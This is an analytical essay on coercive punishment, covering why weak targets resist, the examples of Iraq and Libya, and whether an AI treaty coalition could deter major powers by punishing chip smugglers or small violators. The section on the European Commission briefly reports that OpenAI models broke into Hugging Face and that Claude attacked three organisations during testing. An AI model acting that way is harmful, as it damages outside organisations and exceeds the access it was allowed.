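Most of the small states, banks and exporters in these cases gave way, moved their business elsewhere or complained, and the enforcer was seldom much worse off for punishing them. But the Melians warned Athens that destroying them would turn every remaining neutral into an enemy, and some later enforcers have ended up in long wars or given onlookers a reason to arm. The evidence of backfire comes mainly from military threats, in which a target can lose its territory or its government and so has much more reason to fight back than a country facing a ban on its fish.

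### Weak targets that resist

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Targets complied in full in 41% of them. Surprisingly, stronger states did worse. States that outspent the target on their armed forces succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for states that spent less. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in only six of 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons.

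These are raw comparisons, and Sechser offers them only as patterns worth investigating. A state that threatens a stronger one has probably picked a demand it is confident the target will meet, while a strong state can threaten almost anyone over almost anything with little risk.

His own explanation puts the weak target in the position of the chain store. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a target resists because giving in would damage its reputation and invite further demands. Suppose a strong neighbour demands an island worth 10 to the target. If the target gives it up, there is a 60% chance that the neighbour will come back for something worth 40, so giving in loses the target 34 on average. If it fights, it loses the island anyway and another 20 in the war. But the neighbour now knows what fighting it is like, and the chance of another demand falls to 5%. Fighting therefore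 loses the target 32, and it makes sense to fight a war it expects to lose. (These figures are invented, like those in the other examples below.)

The neighbour could avoid this war by offering something worth 5 in return for the island. Sechser argues that strong states often offer too little or demand too much because they underestimate how much the target fears for its reputation. If this neighbour believed the target saw only a 30% chance of another demand, it would estimate the target's loss from giving in at just 22 and see no need to offer anything.

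In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser uses a later model to show that a strong state is also more tempted to gamble. Suppose a stubborn target would give up 45 to avoid a war and a timid one would give up 65, and the sender thinks the two equally likely. Either target would accept a demand for 45, but a demand for 65 would lead to war half the time. A war would bring the sender gains worth 40, minus whatever it loses by fighting. If it would lose only 10, demanding 65 yields 47.5 on average, so it demands 65. If it would lose 30, demanding 65 yields only 37.5, so it settles for 45. The sender that would lose least by punishing the target is therefore the most likely to make a demand that the target refuses.

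Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border further from Leningrad, and he rejected several Finnish counteroffers because he thought the Finns would not dare to fight. The war began on 30 November and lasted more than three months. Finland lost and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. The Finns had good reason to fear further demands. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

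Haun argues more simply in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that weak states resist when a strong state demands something they or their rulers could not survive giving up, such as home territory or a change of regime. Finland fits this explanation just as well, since Stalin demanded Finnish land.

Haun (2010) compared the two explanations in *On Death Ground*, using 116 crises between great powers and weak states from 1918 to 2003. The great powers got what they wanted in about three-quarters of them, sometimes only by outright war. When they relied on threats or limited force, they succeeded 56% of the time. They did worse when their demands threatened the target's survival. They did better when they had already deployed forces that could attack, although Haun had expected fear of further demands to matter most in those cases.

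This is a doubtful test of Sechser's idea, because an army at the border also makes the original threat more believable. Haun's finding about survival is also fragile, since he says it would lose statistical significance if he reclassified just over 5% of the successes as partial ones.

Sechser later tested his explanation on more than 200 threats in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) and found that targets gave in more readily when they did not expect further challenges. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think he is probably right that targets feared future demands, though they note that his data cannot show this directly. They doubt that targets resist to look tough. A target that expects another demand whatever it does may resist just to keep what it has for as long as it can.

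### When the example fails

Stalin wanted land and was not trying to frighten anyone else, but other governments were watching. They expected a great power to beat a small one, so they would have learned little from an easy victory. Suppose observers are 90% sure that an attacker's army is as good as it looks. A good army would succeed against this target 98% of the time, and one that only looks good would succeed 60% of the time. A success would raise observers' confidence that the army is good to 94%, while a failure would lower it to 31%.

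Fighting badly against a weak opponent casts doubt on a state's strength, even if it may make the state look more determined. The Soviet Union accepted 127,000 deaths to move its border with Finland, which suggested it would bear heavy losses. But the Red Army's poor performance there encouraged Hitler to think he could defeat the Soviet Union quickly. He was wrong, partly because the Soviet Union had learned from the same failure and begun to reform its army.

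UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* compares the Finnish war with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which also followed unsuccessful threats and went badly for the invader. Finland had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War. After watching Russia attack a weaker neighbour that had no such alliance, Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

In Treisman's models, the danger of fighting is that it exhausts money and troops. A long fight can also exhaust the public's patience, which reduces the sender's resolve. In 1973, as the United States was leaving Vietnam, Congress restricted the president's power to wage war without its approval, and in 1976 it banned covert military aid in Angola's civil war. Observers who had watched the United States fight for years in Vietnam to prove its resolve had reason to expect less resolve afterwards. Joshua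 Schwartz's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory*, is about when fighting to demonstrate resolve backfires, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*.

### Iraq as an example to others

Ahsan Butt argued in *Security Studies* in 2019 that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 mainly for the effect on other countries. He thinks that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders wanted to re-establish their country as the world's dominant power, and that defeating the Taliban in Afghanistan was not enough. A quick victory in the heart of the Arab world would impress hostile states such as Syria, Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iraq was a convenient target because it was an old enemy, and a lost war and twelve years of sanctions had weakened its army.

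Private documents from 2001 give this some support. According to an aide's notes from the afternoon of the September 11 attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to know whether the evidence was good enough to hit Saddam Hussein at the same time as Osama bin Laden. On 30 September, Rumsfeld wrote to President George W. Bush that the war had to change the world's political map significantly, and he proposed new regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other states that supported terrorism. He wrote this well before the invasion of Iraq, when he had no need to justify it to the public. But wanting to change the political map isn't quite the same as wanting to frighten other governments.

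Other scholars put more weight on weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained the invasion as an attempt to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons when the United States could not tell how close it was to having them. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), stresses Bush's fear of another attack on Americans. Fear of weapons alone doesn't explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which was much closer to a bomb. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so a government that wasn't trying to build a reputation would also have preferred to fight Iraq.

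Whatever the motive, other governments could see that the United States had attacked the weaker of two enemies. A sender that spares violators because they are hard to punish shows everyone else how to escape punishment. In the example of the two firms, a firm had a 95% chance of being punished if punishing it cost the government 5, and a 20% chance if it cost the government 80. A firm that would lose 100 if punished could therefore cut its expected loss from 95 to 20 by making itself as expensive to punish as the large firm. Most firms have no way to do this, but a state may be able to do it with nuclear weapons.

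Libya is the best evidence that the invasion of Iraq frightened another government into complying. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion, and in December Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly accepts that the invasion made Qaddafi more willing to consider a concession. But Qaddafi still suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack anyway, and they needed many months to persuade him otherwise. He also wanted to end sanctions, which Libya had been trying to do since the 1990s, and Libya had already raised its weapons programmes in secret talks with American officials in 1999.

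In 2003 the United States assured Qaddafi that it would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels captured and killed him. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States arguably broke its word.

North Korea has publicly cited Iraq and Libya as warnings against disarming. In April 2003, its foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that disarming through inspections leads to war instead of preventing it. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, the ministry described Libya's 2003 disarmament deal as a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, its state news agency named Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers who had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes.

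All three statements are public, and they suited a government that wanted to justify its weapons. Outsiders have no internal North Korean records to check them against. North Korea had been working on plutonium since the 1980s, and it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. The fate of Saddam and Qaddafi may have made North Korea less willing to bargain its weapons away, but it was not the reason the country began to build them.

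The evidence from Iran is mixed. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. American troops had just occupied neighbouring Iraq, which must have alarmed Iran's leaders. But an Iranian opposition group had also exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and international inspectors were asking about them. Iran also kept developing its ability to enrich uranium, which can be used in power stations or bombs.

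In March 2011 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly contrasted his country's refusal to give up its nuclear programme with Qaddafi's surrender of Libya's. Four years later, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions, so Libya's example evidently constrained Iran less than the speech suggested.

The claim that others learned from Iraq to arm themselves therefore rests mostly on public statements that governments had an interest in making. Documentary evidence better supports the narrower claim that rulers under threat wanted to know what would happen to them if they complied.

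### Punishment whether or not the target complies

Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. Let q be the chance that a sender punishes a target that defies it, r the chance that it punishes a target that complies, and P the target's loss from punishment. Complying makes sense only if what the target has to give up is worth less than:

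(q − r) × P

Suppose P is 100 and q is 90%. The target will give up anything worth less than 80 if r is 10%, but only something worth less than 20 if r is 70%. A sender that responds to defiance by building up its forces may make the target less willing to give in. If the build-up makes the threat certain, raising q to 100%, but also raises r to 85%, the target will give up only something worth less than 15.

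Cebul and colleagues tested this reasoning in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. Some were told that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had later demanded more from Vietnam.

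On five-point scales, Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and the promise of restraint about 0.2 points less believable. China's good behaviour towards Vietnam made the promise about 0.3 points more believable and did not weaken the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. So a state making a threat can reassure its target without looking soft, at least among survey respondents.

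However, the same experiment is evidence against the idea that strength is a curse. Respondents were less willing to resist when China was stronger, because the more believable threat outweighed the less believable promise. But the respondents were citizens of a superpower deciding about someone else's islands, and the leaders of a weak state might worry much more about what comes after they comply.

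Iraqi records suggest that a weak state stops complying when it expects to be punished anyway. In a discussion of UN weapons inspections, Saddam's minister Tariq Aziz complained that Iraq could do 70% of what the inspectors wanted and they would behave as if it had done nothing. He said the Americans might attack either way because their motives were political. Pauly finds in recordings of Saddam's meetings that Iraq made concessions in the 1990s while trying never to reveal more than its opponents already knew. Iraq stopped making concessions once Saddam decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In March 2003 Bush demanded that Saddam leave Iraq within 48 hours. Haun argues that Bush had decided on war months earlier and was counting on diplomacy to fail.

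Pauly thinks that even a sincere sender can leave a target with no way to escape punishment by complying. The sender may attach one penalty to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. South African leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they believed sanctions would continue as long as apartheid did. A sender may also be unable to control its allies or its own legislature. Or a concession may reveal offences the sender did not know about and lead it to demand more.

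In Pauly's account, something similar happened before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese diplomats offered concessions in late August and early September. President Franklin Roosevelt added new conditions, then ten more in November. Japan's leaders knew how strong the United States was, but they concluded that it would never lift the embargo and chose war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains the decision. An equally plausible explanation is that Roosevelt was asking for more than Japan's government would ever give.

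Criminals face the same problem when they demand ransoms. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and asked for $300 to $600 to unlock each computer. Their threat was credible because they had already carried it out, but a week later only about 300 victims had paid, in many cases because they doubted that paying would get their files back.

A sender that wants to make an example of a target is in a worse position than one that only wants compliance. It benefits when others see the punishment, so it has a reason to punish even a target that has given in. A target that suspects this will estimate a higher r. The sender can prove the target wrong by lifting the punishment promptly, but then observers may think it has become lenient. The United States faced this problem in 2007 when it allowed North Korea to recover the money frozen at Banco Delta Asia.

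### Lowering the risk

The size of the demand matters in every account of why weak states resist. A government can train its customs officers or close a shop selling tiger bone without endangering its own survival, and no army is likely to follow with further demands. Publicity makes resistance more likely. In February 1991 Saddam was prepared to withdraw from Kuwait over three weeks but refused to do it in the 48 hours that President George H. W. Bush allowed. Haun thinks Saddam feared that such a public humiliation would encourage his enemies at home to revolt, as some did after the war.

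A sender can benefit from limits on what it can do. If treaties, distance or other powers make it hard for the sender to make a second demand, the target has less to fear from meeting the first. Haun notes that great powers have often reassured weak states by bringing another great power into the talks or by exchanging concessions step by step. A coalition can make coercion harder, because one member may punish a target that has satisfied all the others. Before the 2015 agreement with Iran, the American government separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy. Congress accepted limits on its power to block sanctions relief, and Israel decided for the time being not to attack on its own. Pauly credits these steps with making the agreement possible, though sanctions had also cut deeply into Iran's oil exports by then.

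The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and was at war with Iran by the following summer. Pauly's cases suggest that a target can overlook promises the sender broke to others if the sender offers it strong enough guarantees, but the United States has now broken a promise to Iran itself.

Punishing the weak is more likely to backfire when observers can make themselves harder to punish. A border bank that fears the Treasury cannot respond by growing as large as ICBC, but a frightened government may be able to find an ally or build a weapon. It is more likely to try if the sender has attacked a weak offender while sparing a strong one. Unequal treatment also weakens the rule's legitimacy, as it did in the campaign against tax havens.

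Even an enforcer with almost no power can change its targets' behavior if they expect the punishment to end. The International Criminal Court has no police and depends on states to make arrests. According to research by Andrew Miller that Pauly cites, armed groups linked to people the court indicted attacked civilians much less often after the indictments. When the indictments stayed in place, the attacks returned to their earlier level.

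## Could an AI agreement restrain a major power by punishing minor violators?

No international agreement limits the capabilities of the AI systems its members may build, so nobody has had to enforce one. But researchers have drafted proposals, and US export controls on AI chips show how one government treats small and large offenders in the same industry.

### What the proposals say about enforcement

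The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

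A member accused of cheating would first have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, an Executive Council could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", such as sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. A member that took such action would have to say publicly what would make it stop, which might reassure the target that complying would end the punishment.

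These measures apply to any state or other actor, whatever its size and whether or not it has joined. But the draft gives its two strongest members special protection. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice only if the Council agreed by consensus. Each power could therefore block such an inspection of its own territory. But any member with credible evidence could still take protective action alone, and the Council would review it afterwards. Each power would thus have to worry mainly about what the other might do by itself.

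Members would also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. If violators kept this promise, the country taking the action would lose much less. But a government that has just broken the agreement's central rule may well break this promise too.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, comes a little closer to distinguishing small violators from large ones. He notes that the United States and China dominate both AI development and world politics, so an agreement between them could bring in their allies. He suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few holdouts, unless they had already acquired too many untracked chips. He admits that leaders might be reluctant to use force, but argues that those frightened enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce the rule on others. This is plausible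 when the violator is small, but if the violator has nuclear weapons, leaders also have to fear a war.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build human-level AI is in no country's interest. They want enforceable agreements with penalties that outweigh the temptation to cheat and perhaps respond to small deviations. But they find a "paucity of concrete proposals" for enforcing such agreements on major actors, and offer severe economic sanctions only as a starting point.

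Their payoff tables help show when a power needs a threat to make it hold back. On the view they oppose, each of two powers gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Each power then does better by racing, whatever the other does. To hold back, a power would have to expect a penalty for racing worth more than 1 if its rival holds back, and more than 2 if its rival races.

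Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation change these payoffs to 5 if both hold back, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They warn that only the order of the numbers means much. Taken literally, though, a power with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Such a power needs reassurance about its rival more than it needs a threat, and punishing a third country does little to reassure it.

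None of the three works suggests punishing small violators in order to frighten large ones.

### Who the minor violators would be

Chip resellers are the likeliest minor violators, because they already exist. On 1 October 2026 American agents arrested the owner of a small Californian technology company. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send China more than $300 million worth of servers. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the same money would buy about 9,600 H100s. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000, so one small company may have moved nearly enough for the lower figure. (This is a rough comparison, since a server contains more than AI chips and newer chips are both faster and dearer.)

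Closing a route like this would do some good even if it deterred nobody. If the buyer were a major power secretly breaking the agreement, it would have fewer chips to do so with. Closing the route might also deter other resellers, since they resemble the one the coalition punished. But the trade could move elsewhere, as Iranian oil and North Korean banking did when the United States sanctioned small Chinese firms.

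A small state might also let someone run an undeclared data centre on its territory. The obvious penalty would be expulsion from the coalition, because the draft lets members sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. Expulsion would hurt a country that makes no chips of its own. It would hurt China less, which has a growing chip industry, and would hardly hurt the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The threat of expulsion may therefore deter a small host but do almost nothing to restrain a major power.

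Small developers are a danger because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. By then, a company that nobody worries about now could train a dangerous model on a modest number of chips. Punishing it afterwards would not undo the harm, because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

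The coalition would therefore have good reasons to stop minor violators whether or not a major power was watching. Stopping them might be hard, however. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

### Would a major power take fright?

Suppose a major power would gain 30 by breaking the agreement and lose 100 if the coalition punished it. It will obey only if it thinks punishment is at least 30% likely. Suppose it also starts with the same beliefs as the large firm in the earlier example, which put the chance of punishment at 20%.

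If the coalition takes a loss of 5 to punish a minor violator, the major power's estimate stays at 20% or rises to 21%, and the power breaks the agreement anyway. If the coalition takes a loss of 50, the estimate rises to between 33% and 40%, depending on how much the power suspects a bluff, and the power obeys. The estimate reaches 30% at a loss of about 33, or about 43 if the power knows that the coalition values its reputation at 10.

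Making an example of a minor violator can therefore work in principle, but the coalition has to give up much more than it would lose by punishing an ordinary reseller. It could get the same result by making the major power easier to punish. If the coalition would lose 70 instead of 80 by punishing the power, the power would put the chance of punishment at 30% without any example.

So far the power has assumed that the coalition would catch it. If it thinks it has an even chance of hiding the violation, the estimated chances of punishment fall from 33% and 40% to about 17% and 20%, and it no longer obeys. As in the two-firm example, a minor case could help by showing that the coalition can detect violations. If the coalition finds a small hidden data centre by tracking electricity use, and the power then puts its own chance of being caught at 90%, the chance of punishment rises to between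 30% and 36%. This is barely enough to make the power obey again, and only because the coalition had also shown that it would accept a loss of 50.

### Larger gains and stronger violators

A gain of 30 may be far too low. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the fear that advanced AI could give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate all the others. A power that expected this might value success at 90, and would then obey only if it thought punishment at least 90% likely. To convince it, the coalition would need to have accepted a loss of nearly 78 in some earlier case. If the power valued success at more than 100, even certain punishment would not stop it. It might also expect to become too strong to punish after succeeding.

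On the other hand, a power that thought superintelligence would escape its control would see no gain in building it, and would obey the agreement without any threat. Whether a government complies probably depends far more on how dangerous it believes the technology to be than on seeing minor violators, such as a reseller in Singapore, punished.

The small number of major powers also makes examples less useful. A Chinese bank can look at how American authorities have treated dozens of other banks, some of them nearly as large as itself. China has few comparable states to look at. It and the United States can also judge each other directly through spies, diplomats and decades of disputes, so the punishment of a minor state adds very little evidence.

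The coalition would also be different. If China belongs to it, China helps decide on and carry out the punishment of a reseller. When China is the violator, the coalition has lost one of its two leading members, and the rest have to punish a former partner. Having taken part in the earlier punishment, China would know how little the members had sacrificed to carry it out, and that China had made part of that sacrifice itself.

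A major power can retaliate, too. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, while the United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and both governments then suspended these measures for a year. China thus had direct evidence that retaliation could make the United States back down, which is stronger than anything it could infer from how the United States treats small firms.

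Barnett worries that governments that expect a ban will stockpile chips before it begins. Small states would have another reason to stockpile if they had seen the coalition punish weak states but bargain with strong ones, much as the invasion of Iraq gave other rulers another reason to want nuclear weapons.

### Whom American chip controls have punished

The American controls on chip exports are the closest thing to an enforced limit on AI hardware, but they are national law, and China never promised to obey them.

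Most of the people American prosecutors have charged are middlemen. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions with 14 defendants. In Florida, a property company that had never completed a deal allegedly bought chips bound for China. In Houston, prosecutors say, Nvidia's markings were replaced at a warehouse with the label of a brand that didn't exist.

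The case closest to a large company involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that smugglers sent real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies, and that a Taiwanese broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. One of Super Micro's founders has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. They may lack evidence that either company knew, since the indictment describes people deceiving inspectors, so the absence of charges doesn't show that the government chose to spare the strong.

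Large companies have sometimes been punished too. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials, one of the biggest makers of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to China's leading chipmaker. Both stayed in business and could go on exporting, while a smuggler is more likely to go to prison.

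In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's ties to China led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, according to Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). By the end of the month Nvidia was again calling him chief executive, and he was due to face questions in both houses of Congress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that legislators have also asked whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia.

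At the same time, the government has allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China legally. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. It allowed sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. On 8 December the Justice Department announced the Houston case, which involved smuggled H100s and H200s. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued rules for such sales in January 2026.

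A government can legally license chip sales that it would punish if they were unlicensed, and licensing lets it choose the buyers and limit the number of chips. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington's objection to selling H200s depended on the price and the state of trade talks. Prosecuting a few more smugglers would do little to change his mind.

On 16 November 2026, the United States took a more expensive step by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's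 access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese developers had been training their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of another route, in which Chinese-owned companies in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia.

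The rule puts American sales at risk and burdens five countries that the United States wants as partners. Officials issued it just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi, and Newsroom America relayed a report that Xi might retaliate. The rule is therefore better evidence of American resolve than the arrest of another smuggler.

Even so, it is hard to call the rule a punishment meant as an example to others. It covers honest buyers in the five countries as well as dishonest ones. Its purpose, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), is to stop Chinese customers from using those data centres remotely. The same article links the rule to the trouble over Huang. A government under pressure at home might have issued the rule regardless of what it wanted Beijing to think.

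### The European Commission starts at the top

The European Commission may be about to start with two of the world's leading AI developers rather than with minor violators. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. So far it has only asked them for information, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies.

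Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. A developer with €40 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats lab incidents as the first test of that power.

The Commission may have chosen large targets for reasons other than reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic had the incidents, and the Act's strictest duties apply only to the most powerful general-purpose models, which few small companies can afford to train. Still, the order of the cases affects what other firms can learn. In the two-firm example, punishing the large firm shows that the government would punish any firm that is no harder to punish, including every small one. If the government backs down, other large firms would conclude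 that they were safe, but small firms would still have little reason to relax, because the chance that it would punish one of them falls only from 95% to 94%.

A real case could end less clearly. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. If a court ruled that it did not, observers would learn about a gap in the law but nothing about the Commission's resolve. Punishing companies for incidents that they disclosed might also discourage others from disclosing theirs.

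Fining OpenAI or Anthropic also wouldn't show that Europe could restrain a major power, because companies can't close a border or stop selling minerals. But the American government could retaliate on their behalf. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. If the Commission imposed a large fine despite such a threat, Washington would learn something about what Europe was willing to lose.

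### Fixing penalties in advance

A coalition could try to make its threats more believable by taking the decision to punish away from politicians. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had such a provision, known as "snapback". If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the agreement, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later.

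Russia and China then refused to recognise them. A treaty can make a penalty automatic on paper, but governments still have to apply it, and those that would lose most by applying it have the best reason to find a legal objection. The EU had a similar problem with its deficit rules. In 2011 it changed them so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers objected. When Spain and Portugal broke the rules five years later, the Commission proposed fines of zero.

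AI hardware might allow a penalty that needs less cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, though their draft does not include them. Another option is a lock that stops a chip from working unless several states keep approving it. If either device cut the cost of punishing the major power from 80 to 20, the power in the example would think punishment 80% likely, and there would be no need to punish a minor violator first to convince it.

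However, a state could use the switch at any time, for instance during a quarrel over Taiwan. A power that feared this would have less reason to comply and might hide some chips that had no switch. The cost to the sender would also probably not fall as far as 20, since a power that had lost its data centres could still withhold rare earths or do something worse.

### Punishing allies and one's own firms

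A sender could also show that it takes the rule seriously by enforcing it on companies and countries it would rather protect. For example, the United States might shut down a forbidden training run by a leading American developer, or stop selling chips to an ally that hid a data centre. It would lose money, political support or influence by doing either, but not by prosecuting a smuggler.

If an American company or an American ally were punished, China could not infer much about its own chance of being punished. An American company has to obey American courts, and an ally that depends on American protection will hesitate to retaliate. The United States penalised its ally Turkey for buying Russian missiles but continued to spare India. Observers may also attribute the punishment of a domestic company to domestic politics. Members of the coalition might object that their own side was bearing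 all the losses.

Punishing one's own firms may be more useful as reassurance. Under the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer, each power will hold back if it is reasonably confident that the other is doing so. If China could verify that the United States had stopped one of its own best developers, it would have good evidence that the United States was holding back. But if the rival government wanted to race regardless, stopping the developer would only improve that government's chance of winning.

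### Moving up to costlier targets

A coalition could work up to the major power by punishing resellers first, then larger companies, then middle-sized states. Suppose it lost 5 by punishing the first target, 20 by punishing the second, and 50 by punishing the third. In the example without bluffing, the power would decide to obey only after the third punishment.

By then the coalition would have lost 75, nearly as much as the 80 it would lose by punishing the major power itself. Once it had started, it would also have to keep going. If it punished the target that cost 20 but spared the one that cost 50, the power could conclude that the coalition's resolve was below 50, and its estimate of the chance of being punished would drop to zero. The American campaign against Chinese refineries similarly moved from small ones to Hengli, at which point China ordered its companies to disobey the sanctions.

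Whether the risk is worth taking depends on whether the power is already deterred. At an estimate of 20% it is not, because it needs 30%. A test that costs 50 would raise the estimate to 40% for half of all possible coalitions and lower it to zero for the other half. The resolute half would gain the power's compliance, and the irresolute half would lose nothing, since the power was going to break the agreement anyway. But if the power had only 15 to gain from a violation, it would already comply at 20%, and the same test would cause a violation for half of the coalitions. A coalition whose strongest member is already complying therefore has reason to avoid such a test.

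### Concentrating enforcement

The economists Henrik Lando and Steven Shavell argued in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (2004) that an enforcer that threatens everyone weakly may deter nobody. Suppose ten similar states would each gain 30 by cheating and lose 100 if punished, and the coalition has enough inspectors to give each of them a 20% chance of punishment. All ten cheat, but if the coalition sends the same inspectors to only six of them, each of the six faces a 33% chance and obeys.

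If the coalition inspects six states and not the other four, those four cheat freely. Partial enforcement can still greatly reduce ordinary crimes such as burglary, but it is much less reassuring if one hidden project could produce a superintelligence. Developers could also move to the four uninspected states, and the six could fairly complain that the coalition was singling them out.

Mark Kleiman, who studied drug policy and crime, proposed a way round this in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). The enforcer announces whom it will punish first, and moves to the next name once the first one behaves. Suppose two states would each gain 30 by cheating and lose 50 if punished, and the coalition can punish only one. If both cheat and it picks one at random, each loses 25 on average, which is less than the 30 it gains, so both cheat. If the coalition promises always to punish state A first, A would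 be certain to lose 50 by cheating, so it obeys. State B is then the only possible violator and would also be certain to be punished, so it obeys too, and the coalition doesn't have to punish anyone.

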